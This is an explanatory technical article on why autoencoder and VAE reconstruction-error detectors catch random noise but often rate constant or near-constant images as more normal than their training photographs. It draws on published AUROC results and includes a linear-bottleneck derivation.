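# Why reconstruction-based out-of-distribution detection can fail on noise, constant and near-constant images

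## How reconstruction error is used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution (ID). Detection matters because a model returns an answer for any input it receives. A classifier trained on animals, for example, will label an X-ray as some animal, perhaps with high confidence. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) sorts detection methods into four families, one of which relies on reconstruction. A detector of this kind compresses an input, rebuilds it from the compressed version and measures how much the result differs from the original.

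The usual tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output through a narrow middle. Researchers have used autoencoders to detect unfamiliar inputs since at least 1995. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the CMS experiment has a few microseconds to decide which particle collisions to keep, and two of its algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA, select unusual ones. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that they selected more than four billion events during 2024. CICADA's score comes from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. AXOL1TL at first took its score from the encoder alone, but its 2025 version switched to squared reconstruction error, according to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026). In *J-PLUS* (2026), astronomers use an autoencoder to find unusual sources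 in the sky survey of that name.

Reconstruction-based detectors easily separate random static from ordinary pictures. But depending on the training set and the score used, some of them rate almost every single-colour image as more normal than the photographs they were trained on.

### From image to alarm

Take a colour photograph 32 pixels square. To a computer it is a list $x$ of $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The encoder $f_e$ maps this list to a much shorter one, the code $z = f_e(x)$. A typical code has 100 numbers, the size that Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, chose for their models. The code is the bottleneck: all the information the decoder receives about the photograph passes through those 100 numbers. The decoder $f_d$ then produces a full-sized image again, $\hat{x} = f_d(z)$, and the reconstruction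 error compares the two. The most common choice is the mean squared error over all $D$ pixel values:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(x_i - \hat{x}_i\right)^2$$

Suppose a four-pixel image has the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Three pixels are off by 0.1 and one is exact, so the mean squared error is $0.03/4 = 0.0075$. CICADA calculates its error the same way. Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025), in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, describe its input as an 18 by 14 map of energy deposits around the beam, in effect a 252-pixel image. The autoencoder is too big for the trigger hardware, so a network about a thirtieth of its size learns to predict the error directly from the map.

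The detector flags an input $x$ if its reconstruction error $e(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Typically, one runs the trained model on normal images held out from training and sets $\tau$ at the value that, say, 95% of their errors fall below. About one normal image in twenty will then set off a false alarm. The images are held out because a network tends to reconstruct its own training images better than new ones, so using training images would make the threshold too low. Practitioners don't always hold images out. DataEval, a software library that includes this kind of detector, also defaults to 95%, but its fitting routine computes the threshold from the same data it uses to train the model.

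Other fields adapt the rule. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, train on radar returns that contain no target, then choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and derive the threshold from it. In one CMS search, the threshold varies with the mass of the event because, as Vami explains, a single threshold would flag heavy events merely for being rare. The *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a cosmology competition, describes a two-sided rule that also flags unusually small errors, which the ordinary one-sided rule accepts.

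### What training leaves open

Reconstruction-based detection assumes that a model trained only on normal data reconstructs normal patterns more accurately than abnormal ones, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) states. This is plausible because a network that compresses 3,072 numbers into 100 can reconstruct its training images well only by exploiting their regularities, so it should reconstruct an image without those regularities poorly.

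Nothing in the training procedure enforces this, however. Training adjusts the weights of the network to reduce the average error over the $N$ training images,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e(x_n),$$

and this sum has no term for any other image. A network that reproduced every possible input perfectly would reach the lowest possible loss, and it would never raise an alarm. The bottleneck is there to rule out that extreme, but it leaves plenty of room short of it. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, show this with data simple enough to plot, points in the plane grouped in eight clusters. Their autoencoder also gave small errors in the empty gaps between the clusters. When they made the code larger than the input, three numbers for a two-number point, the network came close to copying everything.

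Yoon and colleagues call the accurate reconstruction of an input unlike anything in the training data *outlier reconstruction*. They use the term *decoder manifold* for the set of all images the decoder can produce, over every possible code. Training pulls this set towards the training images but does not stop it from passing through other regions too. If an unfamiliar image lies on the manifold in one of those regions, the model can reproduce it almost unchanged. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, make the same point about the loss, which constrains a model on normal samples but puts no bound on what it can reproduce elsewhere. They conclude that the assumption that unfamiliar inputs reconstruct poorly is not reliable in general.

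A probability model would seem to be better protected than a plain autoencoder against treating unfamiliar inputs as familiar. Its probabilities must add up to one, so assigning more probability to the training images leaves less for all other inputs. A plain autoencoder has no such constraint, so it can learn to reconstruct the training images well without reconstructing other inputs badly.

### The variational autoencoder and its two scores

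The variational autoencoder (VAE) turns the same architecture into a probability model. It describes each image as the result of two steps. First a code $z$ comes out of a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the *prior*, usually a standard Gaussian. Then the decoder turns the code into a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x \mid z)$, where $\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights. The likelihood of an image is the average over all codes that could have produced it:

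$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

Nobody can compute this integral directly when the code has many dimensions. The encoder, with weights $\phi$, supplies a way round. For each image it outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over codes, $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, the *approximate posterior*, which concentrates on the codes that plausibly explain that image. With it one can calculate a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood, the *evidence lower bound* or ELBO:

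$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

The first part, the reconstruction term, is estimated by drawing a code from the encoder's distribution, decoding it, and computing how probable the original pixels are under the decoder's output. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image lies from the prior. For Gaussians with means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$ it equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2)$. It is zero only when the encoder returns the prior, in which case the code carries no information about the image. Training maximises the bound, again averaged over the training images only.

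If a VAE's decoder distribution is a Gaussian with fixed variance $s^2$ around the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, then $\log p_\theta(x \mid z)$ is $-D\,e(x)/2s^2$ plus a constant, so a smaller squared error means a better reconstruction term. This does not hold for every VAE. Xiao and colleagues use a decoder that gives a separate probability to each of the 256 brightness levels a pixel can take, so a prediction close to the true level need not give a better reconstruction term than one far from it.

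A VAE offers two anomaly scores. One is the reconstruction error without the KL term, as for a plain autoencoder. The other is the negative log-likelihood, which has to be estimated. Xiao and colleagues estimate it by drawing several codes $z^1,\dots,z^K$ from $q_\phi(z\mid x)$, averaging the ratios $p_\theta(x\mid z^k)\,p(z^k)/q_\phi(z^k\mid x)$ and taking the negative logarithm. Papers often convert the result to *bits per dimension*, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values in the image. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of every pixel value would score 8, and a lower score means that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

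Yoon and colleagues warn against treating reconstruction error and likelihood as interchangeable. Reconstruction error compares an image with one decoded version of itself, while likelihood also depends on how probable the code is, so the two can rank the same images differently. In practice, VAEs also reconstruct some outliers well and give them high likelihoods, even though their total probability is fixed.

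### Grading a detector

The most common metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher suspicion score than a random ID image, with ties counted as half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies. Suppose three ID images have errors of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.030, and two OOD images have errors of 0.025 and 0.040. The OOD image at 0.040 has a larger error than all three ID images, and the one at 0.025 has a larger error than two of them. The OOD image therefore has the larger error in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

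If the two OOD images instead have errors of 0.001 and 0.002, their errors are lower in all six comparisons and the AUROC is 0. Random scores would rank the OOD image higher in about half the pairs, giving an AUROC of about 0.5. At 0, the errors separate the two groups completely but in the wrong direction, and the threshold rule would flag neither OOD image. Reversing the rule would fix this test, but the detector would then miss every input with a large error. An AUROC well below 0.5 is an *inverted ranking*.

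Reported AUROCs fall all along this scale. CICADA's autoencoder reached 0.81 and 0.85 on two kinds of top-quark event, so a random event of the first kind scores higher than a random ordinary collision about four times in five. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on every handwritten digit except 1 and got an AUROC of 0.131 when they tested it on 1s. They suspect that the other nine digits contain enough of the right visual features to rebuild a 1. A VAE on the same task got 0.391 when scored by reconstruction error and 0.326 when scored by likelihood.

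AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one, so detectors are also graded by their false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define this metric with in-distribution (ID) as the positive class, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same. The threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD images that also pass. If 40 out of 100 OOD images pass, the rate is 0.40, and lower is better. A false positive here is an OOD image that the detector fails to flag, rather than a false alarm as in everyday usage.

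It is also the reverse of usage at CMS, where a false positive is an ordinary collision that the trigger keeps by mistake. Gerlach and colleagues use the term this way when they write that triggers run at false positive rates far below one in a thousand. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, names OOD as the positive class but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of ID data are correctly classified. If OOD were the positive class, that rate would be 5% for every detector, so ID must be the positive class for this metric. AUROC stays the same when the classes are swapped and the score is reversed, so it does not have this problem.

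### The test images

Four public datasets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, light strokes on a black background.
- Fashion-MNIST: greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in the same format.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs, 32 pixels square, of ten classes such as dogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers.

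A typical experiment trains a model on one dataset and treats another as OOD. Xiao and colleagues resize all images to 32 by 32 pixels and compare 5,000 from each dataset. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, they copy greyscale images into all three colour channels, and for one trained on Fashion-MNIST, they keep only the first channel of colour images.

In a synthetic *noise image*, each pixel value is drawn independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 255. A *constant image* uses one such random value per channel for every pixel, so it is a flat grey in greyscale and a flat random colour otherwise. Only 256 greyscale constant images are possible, so a test set of 5,000 repeats each about twenty times. A *near-constant image* is a constant image plus low-amplitude variation, such as weak sensor noise.

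The method for generating noise differs between papers. Liang and colleagues use uniform noise and also Gaussian noise with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping sets about 62% of the Gaussian values to exactly 0 (fully dark) or exactly 1 (fully bright).

Xiao and colleagues' noise images and constant images differ only in how their pixel values relate to each other. In both types, the value at any given pixel is uniformly distributed from 0 to 255 across images. Pixel values within a noise image are independent, while each channel of a constant image has the same value everywhere.

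## What detectors score on noise and on constant images

A detector trained on CIFAR-10 photographs should flag both random noise and a constant grey image, since neither resembles a dog or a truck. Yoon and colleagues tested a plain autoencoder on both kinds of image and got an AUROC of 1.0 on noise and 0.006 on constant grey. The second score means that a random grey image had a larger reconstruction error than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in only about six of every thousand comparisons.

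If the threshold lets 95% of the photographs pass, the detector would flag 5% of the photographs and fewer than 1% of the grey squares. Each flagged grey square has a larger error than at least 95% of the photographs, so if the detector flags a share $f$ of the grey squares, the AUROC is at least $0.95f$. Since the AUROC is 0.006, $f$ cannot exceed about 0.6%.

Detection works when the autoencoder reconstructs out-of-distribution images worse than images like those in its training set. It reconstructs noise worse than such photographs, but grey squares better. AUROC depends only on the order of the errors, so the score of 0.006 for grey squares does not by itself show that the autoencoder reconstructs them exactly. But Yoon and colleagues also report that most autoencoders reconstruct constant images with markedly low error.

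### Models trained on photographs

The comparison covered seven standard models. Four were autoencoders: the plain autoencoder and three variants of it, the VAE, the denoising autoencoder and the Wasserstein autoencoder. The denoising autoencoder learns to restore images after Gaussian noise is added, and the Wasserstein autoencoder pushes the overall distribution of the training images' codes towards a fixed prior. The other three models, Glow, PixelCNN++ and IGEBM, do not reconstruct images. Glow is an invertible network that computes exact likelihoods, PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and IGEBM is an energy-based model, which gives each image a single number that is lower for more probable images.

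Yoon and colleagues trained these models on CIFAR-10 and, except for IGEBM, also on ImageNet32, which contains more than a million varied photographs shrunk to 32 pixels square. They tested the models on 4,000 noise images, 4,000 constant images, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Their constant images are all grey, with the same value in all three colour channels. In each cell below, the first AUROC is for the model trained on CIFAR-10 and the second is for the model trained on ImageNet32.

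| Model | Constant grey | Noise | SVHN | CelebA | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.006 / 0.005 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.175 / 0.102 | 0.655 / 0.325 | 0.650 / 0.915 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.001 / 0.069 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.175 / 0.102 | 0.669 / 0.426 | 0.671 / 0.991 |
| VAE, reconstruction error | 0.002 / 0.030 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.191 / 0.132 | 0.662 / 0.501 | 0.700 / 0.936 |
| VAE, likelihood | 0.002 / 0.028 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.185 / 0.132 | 0.684 / 0.545 | 0.767 / 0.950 |
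| Wasserstein autoencoder | 0.000 / 0.069 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.168 / 0.081 | 0.652 / 0.364 | 0.649 / 0.991 |
| Glow | 0.384 / 0.413 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.260 / 0.169 | 0.419 / 0.479 | 0.222 / 0.856 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.000 / 0.000 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.074 / 0.027 | 0.639 / 0.238 | 0.013 / 0.004 |
| IGEBM | 0.192 / – | 1.0 / – | 0.371 / – | 0.477 / – | 0.216 / – |

No autoencoder gets an AUROC above 0.07 on constant images. For the VAE, scoring by reconstruction error or by likelihood gives almost the same result. Training on ImageNet32 instead of CIFAR-10 provided over twenty times as many images, but the plain autoencoder's AUROC on constant images went from 0.006 to 0.005, and its AUROC on SVHN and CelebA also fell.

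All the autoencoders trained on the same dataset shared one architecture except for the width of the bottleneck, and the ImageNet32 models were larger than the CIFAR-10 models. For each method, Yoon and colleagues tried eight bottleneck widths from 2 to 256 numbers and kept the one that best separated the training photographs from MNIST digits, which they used only for this choice. This gives every method the same chance to do well, but it may inflate the scores in the Fashion-MNIST column. Clothes on a black background look much more like digits on a black background than SVHN images or grey squares do, so a width that works well for detecting digits may also work well for detecting clothes.

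### How solid the noise result is

The scores in the noise column are all perfect partly because of how Yoon and colleagues chose the methods. They treat noise as a sanity check, reasoning that if a model separates noise perfectly, its poor scores elsewhere cannot come from failed training. They left out DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with a density model of its codes, because they could not train it on CIFAR-10 to an AUROC of 1.0 on noise. The table therefore cannot show how often a reconstruction-based detector misses noise.

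In separate work, Xiao and colleagues scored VAEs by likelihood and got an AUROC of 1 on noise whether the training set was Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The result held when they changed the weight on the KL term from 0.1 to 10, and when they varied the number of convolution channels from a quarter to four times the original.

Detectors almost always catch noise, but *Resultant* (2024) reports one clear exception. It repeats the likelihood test with a different VAE, which has a code of 200 numbers and a decoder that gives neighbouring brightness levels similar probabilities. Trained on CIFAR-10, this VAE scored only 0.718 on random images. The same design scored 1.0 after training on CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size and format with 100 classes, and 0.998 after training on Fashion-MNIST. These figures are averages over five runs, so one or two bad runs might account for the low score.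 The paper's description of its datasets does not define the random images.

### Constant images and the training set

The training set can reverse the result on constant images. The table gives the AUROCs that Xiao and colleagues obtained with plain likelihood, with one column for each training set. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, NotMNIST contains letters in various typefaces, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes. A dash marks a pair with no reported result.

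| Test images | Trained on Fashion-MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.928 | 0.258 | 0.213 |
| MNIST | 0.201 | 0.008 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | 0.074 | 1 |
| KMNIST | 0.731 | – | – |
| NotMNIST | 0.943 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | – | 0.982 |
| SVHN | 0.999 | 0.193 | – |
| LSUN | – | 0.494 | – |
| CelebA | – | 0.465 | – |

The VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST detects most constant images, while the VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN score most of them as more normal than real test photographs. Changing the KL weight or the number of channels does not remove this difference. Across these variants, the AUROC on constant images stays between 0.928 and 0.982 for Fashion-MNIST and between 0.218 and 0.319 for CIFAR-10.

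The average likelihoods behind these scores, in bits per dimension, show the same reversal. For the CIFAR-10 model, constant images average 2.49 and CIFAR-10 test images 4.12, so the model assigns constant images a much higher likelihood than photographs. For the Fashion-MNIST model, constant images average 4.21 and Fashion-MNIST test images 3.20. Noise is the least likely under both models, averaging 5.98 and 8.89 respectively.

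However, the 5.98 cannot be in bits, because uniform noise over 256 levels carries 8 bits per pixel value and no probability model can average less than that on it. Xiao and colleagues at one point give the gap between noise and CIFAR-10 images as 1.86 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and 5.98 nats would be about 8.6 bits. If the CIFAR-10 figures are in nats, converting them to bits would multiply them all by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUROCs would not change.

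The scores of the constant images also vary widely, which the averages don't show. Under the CIFAR-10 model, constant images score on average 1.63 below the photographs, while SVHN images score only 0.49 below (3.63 against 4.12). Yet SVHN has the lower AUROC, 0.193 against 0.258 for the constant images. This is possible only if the constant images' scores are much more spread out, with some flat colours scoring well above the typical photograph.

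That spread may be one reason why the VAE of Yoon and colleagues did so much worse on constant images, scoring 0.002. Their constant images were all grey, while those of Xiao and colleagues could be any colour, including saturated ones that rarely fill a photograph. But the two VAEs also had different decoders, and neither experiment separates the two effects. The two VAEs' scores differ even more on Fashion-MNIST. After training on CIFAR-10, the VAE of Yoon and colleagues scored 0.767 by likelihood and that of Xiao and colleagues scored 0.074. Yoon and colleagues used MNIST digits to help choose the size of their code, while Xiao and colleagues fixed theirs at 100 numbers, which may explain some of the difference.

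*Resultant* repeated the test in 2024 and found the same main result. Its VAE scored 0.949 on constant images after training on Fashion-MNIST, but almost 0 after training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Plain reconstruction error also depends on the training set. Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder scored 0.934 on constant grey images when trained on MNIST and 0.006 when trained on CIFAR-10. The MNIST-trained autoencoder still reproduced an entirely black image well, so even it misses some constant images.

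Scores on constant images also depend on the model. When Xiao and colleagues trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST, constant images averaged 1.35 bits per dimension and Fashion-MNIST images 3.25, the opposite order to their VAE. Their PixelCNN agreed with the VAE, at 4.01 for constants and 2.68 for Fashion-MNIST. Some models trained on CIFAR-10 rank constants correctly more often than not. *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.648 for NVAE, a VAE with many layers of codes. It also quotes 0.71 for PixelCNN++ from earlier work, whereas Yoon and colleagues measured 0.000. Because results for the same architecture can differ this much, a score on "constant images" is hard to interpret without details of the test set and the training.

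### Real images

A detector can catch both kinds of synthetic image and still miss real out-of-distribution images. The VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST scores 1 on noise and 0.928 on constants, but only 0.201 on MNIST. It scores handwritten digits as more normal than Fashion-MNIST images in about four out of five comparisons. MNIST averages 2.18 bits per dimension, against 3.20 for Fashion-MNIST. The VAE in *Resultant* has similar scores, with 0.998 on random images, 0.949 on constants and 0.235 on MNIST.

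The MNIST autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues shows the same problem with reconstruction error. It scores 1.0 on noise, close to 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.934 on constant images and 0.885 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Yoon and colleagues also made two test sets from digits. The autoencoder scored 0.761 on images that joined the top of one digit to the bottom of a different one, and 0.523, barely better than chance, on digits with the top or bottom half blacked out.

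Whole digits can be just as hard to detect. When Yoon and colleagues held out digits other than 1, the plain autoencoder did well on some, such as 8 (0.902) and 6 (0.844), but was near chance on 7 (0.542) and 9 (0.537). *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* reports that an autoencoder trained on every digit except 9 scored 0.954 on constant images and 0.113 on 9s. These scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which also reach 1 for a perfect detector but have a chance level equal to the share of OOD images in the test.

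Researchers have since found the same weakness in autoencoders without using either synthetic set. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct points far from all its training data with zero error, and so miss anomalies there. Yamaç and colleagues trained on only the digits 4, 5 and 7, and note in particular that an autoencoder may reconstruct the digit 1 with a small error.

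A detector can also fail on constant images and still do well on real ones. The VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on SVHN has an AUROC of 0.213 on constants, but 0.982 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Training on CIFAR-10 and testing on SVHN instead lowers the AUROC from 0.982 to 0.193. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) finds the same asymmetry with likelihoods from a continuous normalising flow, a different kind of generative model. When the flow is trained on SVHN, its likelihoods separate CIFAR-10 and CelebA from SVHN well, but they fail consistently when the roles are swapped.

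## Why noise is reconstructed badly whatever the model has learned

In the results Yoon and colleagues report for photographs, every autoencoder scored 1.0 on noise, whether it was trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet32. A code much shorter than the image is enough to explain this. Independent random pixels have no regularities that would let a short code represent them, so the bottleneck discards most of the noise, and the discarded part becomes reconstruction error. For a linear autoencoder, this error depends on the variance of the noise, the number of pixel values and the length of the code, but hardly at all on the training images.

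### How much noise fits through a linear bottleneck

A linear autoencoder has one linear layer as its encoder and another as its decoder. Write $n$ for the number of pixel values in an image (the $D$ of the error formula) and $d$ for the length of the code. The decoder builds every image from an average image $\mu$ plus a weighted sum of $d$ fixed patterns, so the decoder manifold is a flat $d$-dimensional plane in an $n$-dimensional space. As *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* explains, a fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same plane as principal component analysis, which picks the $d$ directions along which the training images vary most. It then replaces each input with the closest point on that plane:

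$$\hat{x} = \mu + P(x - \mu)$$

Here $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the $d$ directions.

Now let every pixel of the input equal mid-grey plus a random deviation, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose first that the plane passes through the flat mid-grey image. Then only the deviations $\varepsilon$ contribute to the error:

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert (I-P)\,\varepsilon \rVert^2$$

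Noise of this kind is *white*, meaning that it has the same variance $\sigma^2$ along every direction in the space of images. Its total expected energy is therefore $n\sigma^2$. The plane covers $d$ of the $n$ perpendicular directions, so the reconstruction keeps $d\sigma^2$ and loses the rest. Dividing the loss by $n$ gives the expected error per pixel value:

$$\mathbb{E}[e] = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{d}{n}\right)$$

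The error in the formula depends on the number of patterns, $d$, but not on which patterns the model has learned. Suppose a four-pixel image is encoded as one number, and the single pattern is flat grey. The reconstruction sets all four pixels to their average, which has variance $\sigma^2/4$, so it keeps a quarter of the noise energy on average and the expected error is $\frac{3}{4}\sigma^2$. A checkerboard pattern would give the same expected error.

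If the plane doesn't pass through the mid-grey image, the error grows by the squared distance from the plane to that image, divided by $n$. The error also grows if the encoder doesn't give the closest point on the plane. The formula therefore gives the lowest expected error that noise can have under any model with a linear decoder.

### The gap between noise and photographs

A colour image 32 pixels square has $n = 3{,}072$ values. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has variance $1/12$, or about 0.083. With a code of 128 numbers, the bottleneck keeps $128/3{,}072$, about 4%, of the noise, and the expected error is

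$$\frac{1}{12}\left(1 - \frac{128}{3072}\right) \approx 0.080.$$

Individual noise images have errors very close to this figure. The squared deviation of a single uniform pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.075, but an image's error averages roughly 3,000 such values, which reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about 55, to about 0.0013. Nearly all noise images therefore have errors between 0.076 and 0.084.

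Trained models reconstruct photographs much more accurately. Chadebec, Vincent and Allassonnière (2022), in *Pythae*, compared 19 kinds of autoencoder on the same tasks, using a code of 256 numbers for CIFAR-10. El-Geresy and Gündüz (2025), in *Adversarial Jamming for Autoencoder Distribution Matching*, used a code of 64 numbers. The table compares some of their average errors on CIFAR-10 with the error the linear formula gives for uniform noise at the same code length.

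| Model | Code length | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on noise, from the formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (Chadebec and colleagues) | 256 | 0.0028 | 0.076 | 27 |
| VAE (Chadebec and colleagues) | 256 | 0.0162 | 0.076 | 4.7 |
| VAE (El-Geresy and Gündüz) | 64 | 0.0116 | 0.082 | 7.0 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder (El-Geresy and Gündüz) | 64 | 0.0105 | 0.082 | 7.8 |

The comparison assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. If the published errors were computed on a scale from −1 to 1, converting them to the 0-to-1 scale divides them by four, which widens the gap.

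A gap between average errors does not guarantee an AUROC of 1.0, since a few badly reconstructed photographs could still overlap with the noise. Errors cannot be negative, so for the plain autoencoder at most one photograph in 25 can have an error above about 0.07, which is 25 times the average. Practically every noise image has a larger error than that, so the AUROC must be at least about 0.96. For the VAE in the first pair, the same argument gives a lower bound of only about 0.77. The actual AUROCs should be higher than these bounds, because an error of 0.07 means that a typical pixel is off by more than a quarter of the full range, and a trained model rarely does that badly on a photograph. The perfect scores that Yoon and colleagues measured are consistent with this.

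### Networks that are not linear

Real autoencoders have curved decoder manifolds, and a manifold with enough folds could in principle pass close to every possible image, much as a long scribble can cover a page. The linear result therefore applies to real autoencoders only if the network is limited in some way.

Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Their encoder has one layer and their decoder can have several. As long as the same units stay active, such a network acts as a single matrix, and because everything passes through $d$ numbers, that matrix responds to at most $d$ directions of its input. Other inputs activate other units and so bring other sets of directions into play. The number of such sets is huge but finite, and Heckel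 and colleagues show that even the most favourable one captures little of a random input. If the decoder layers have widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, then with high probability the output $H(\varepsilon)$ for Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\lVert H(\varepsilon)\rVert^2 \leq 5\,\frac{d}{n}\,\log(2 n_1 n_2 \cdots n_L)\,\lVert \varepsilon\rVert^2.$$

The proof assumes nothing about what the network has learned except that the network never more than doubles the energy of its input. It also requires a very short code, with $32\,d\log(2n_1\cdots n_L)$ no larger than $n$. For a 3,072-value image and a one-layer decoder, the code can have at most 11 numbers, and the bound then allows up to 16% of the noise energy through. A code of 128 numbers is far too long. The theorem therefore supports the dependence on $d/n$ but does not establish the figure of 0.080 for a deep network.

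In the same paper, Heckel and colleagues tested this dependence on trained networks. They trained two autoencoders on MNIST, one with a code of 10 numbers and one with 20. They added noise of increasing strength to test digits, searched for the code whose decoded image came closest to each noisy digit, and compared that image with the clean original. The error grew in proportion to the noise variance, about twice as fast for the longer code. A decoder that had learned digits thus let noise through in proportion to the length of its code, as in the linear case. Heckel and colleagues wanted to remove noise from images, but in a detector the removed noise counts as reconstruction error, which causes the image to be flagged as out-of-distribution.

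These results concern squared error. They do not directly cover likelihood scores such as the one behind the 0.718 on random images in *Resultant*.

### Separating noise without learning much

Training can greatly reduce the error on photographs, but it barely changes the error on noise. A linear model that used 128 random directions instead of learned ones would still lose 96% of the noise energy, and its error on noise would still be at least 0.080. Unlike a trained model, it would also lose about 96% of the variation in photographs.

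A model that ignores its input and always outputs the average CIFAR-10 image can partly separate noise from photographs. Its error is slightly above 0.083 on noise and averages roughly 0.06 on the photographs, so noise scores as more suspicious than a typical photograph. Some photographs would still score higher than noise, since an all-white picture, for example, has an error of 0.25 against a mid-grey average. The model's AUROC would therefore be below 1.0, so a perfect score on CIFAR-10 is evidence that training improved on this baseline.

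Separating noise from handwritten digits requires even less of a model. If a model always outputs a black image, its error is the average of the squared pixel values, which is $1/3$ in expectation for uniform noise. A digit can reach that error only if its strokes cover at least a third of the frame, and few do. This model therefore separates noise from MNIST almost perfectly without any training.

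The average squared difference between horizontally neighbouring pixels measures only local variation and uses no learned weights, yet it should also separate noise from photographs. For uniform noise it is $2\sigma^2 = 1/6$, with little spread. For a photograph to match that value, one neighbouring pair in six would have to jump from black to white if all the other pairs were equal. Ordinary photographs change much more gradually, so nearly all of them should score below the noise. Every constant image scores zero, the least suspicious value possible, so this score would invert the ranking on constant images. The autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 likewise separated noise and inverted the ranking on constant images.

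Yoon and colleagues use noise as a sanity check on training, which is reasonable if failed training means that the model reconstructs photographs hardly better than noise. But a model can pass this check without having learned what makes a photograph normal, because the local roughness of noise alone is enough to make it harder to reconstruct.

The noise test does rule out an identity map, a network that copies every input and so would reconstruct noise as accurately as photographs. A linear code would have to keep about 2,900 of the 3,072 numbers for uniform noise to pass a threshold of 0.005. But a network can be far from an identity map and still reconstruct outliers. Yoon and colleagues show an autoencoder trained on MNIST that fails to reproduce a picture of a shirt but copies characters from other alphabets.

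### When the noise is weaker

The error is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so halving the noise amplitude cuts the error to a quarter. If the model reproduces the flat part of a near-constant image exactly, the only error left is from the noise that the bottleneck discards, $\sigma^2(1 - d/n)$.

The next table applies the formula to 32-pixel colour images and a code of 128 numbers. The threshold of 0.005 is illustrative and is a little under twice the average error of the plain autoencoder in *Pythae*. The second column converts the amplitude to brightness levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

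| Standard deviation of the noise | In brightness levels | Expected error | At a threshold of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.289 (uniform, full range) | 74 | 0.080 | Flagged |
| 0.10 | 26 | 0.0096 | Flagged |
| 0.072 | 18 | 0.0050 | Borderline |
| 0.05 | 13 | 0.0024 | Passes as normal |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0004 | Passes as normal |

For any threshold $\tau$, the borderline amplitude is

$$\sigma^* = \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{1 - d/n}}.$$

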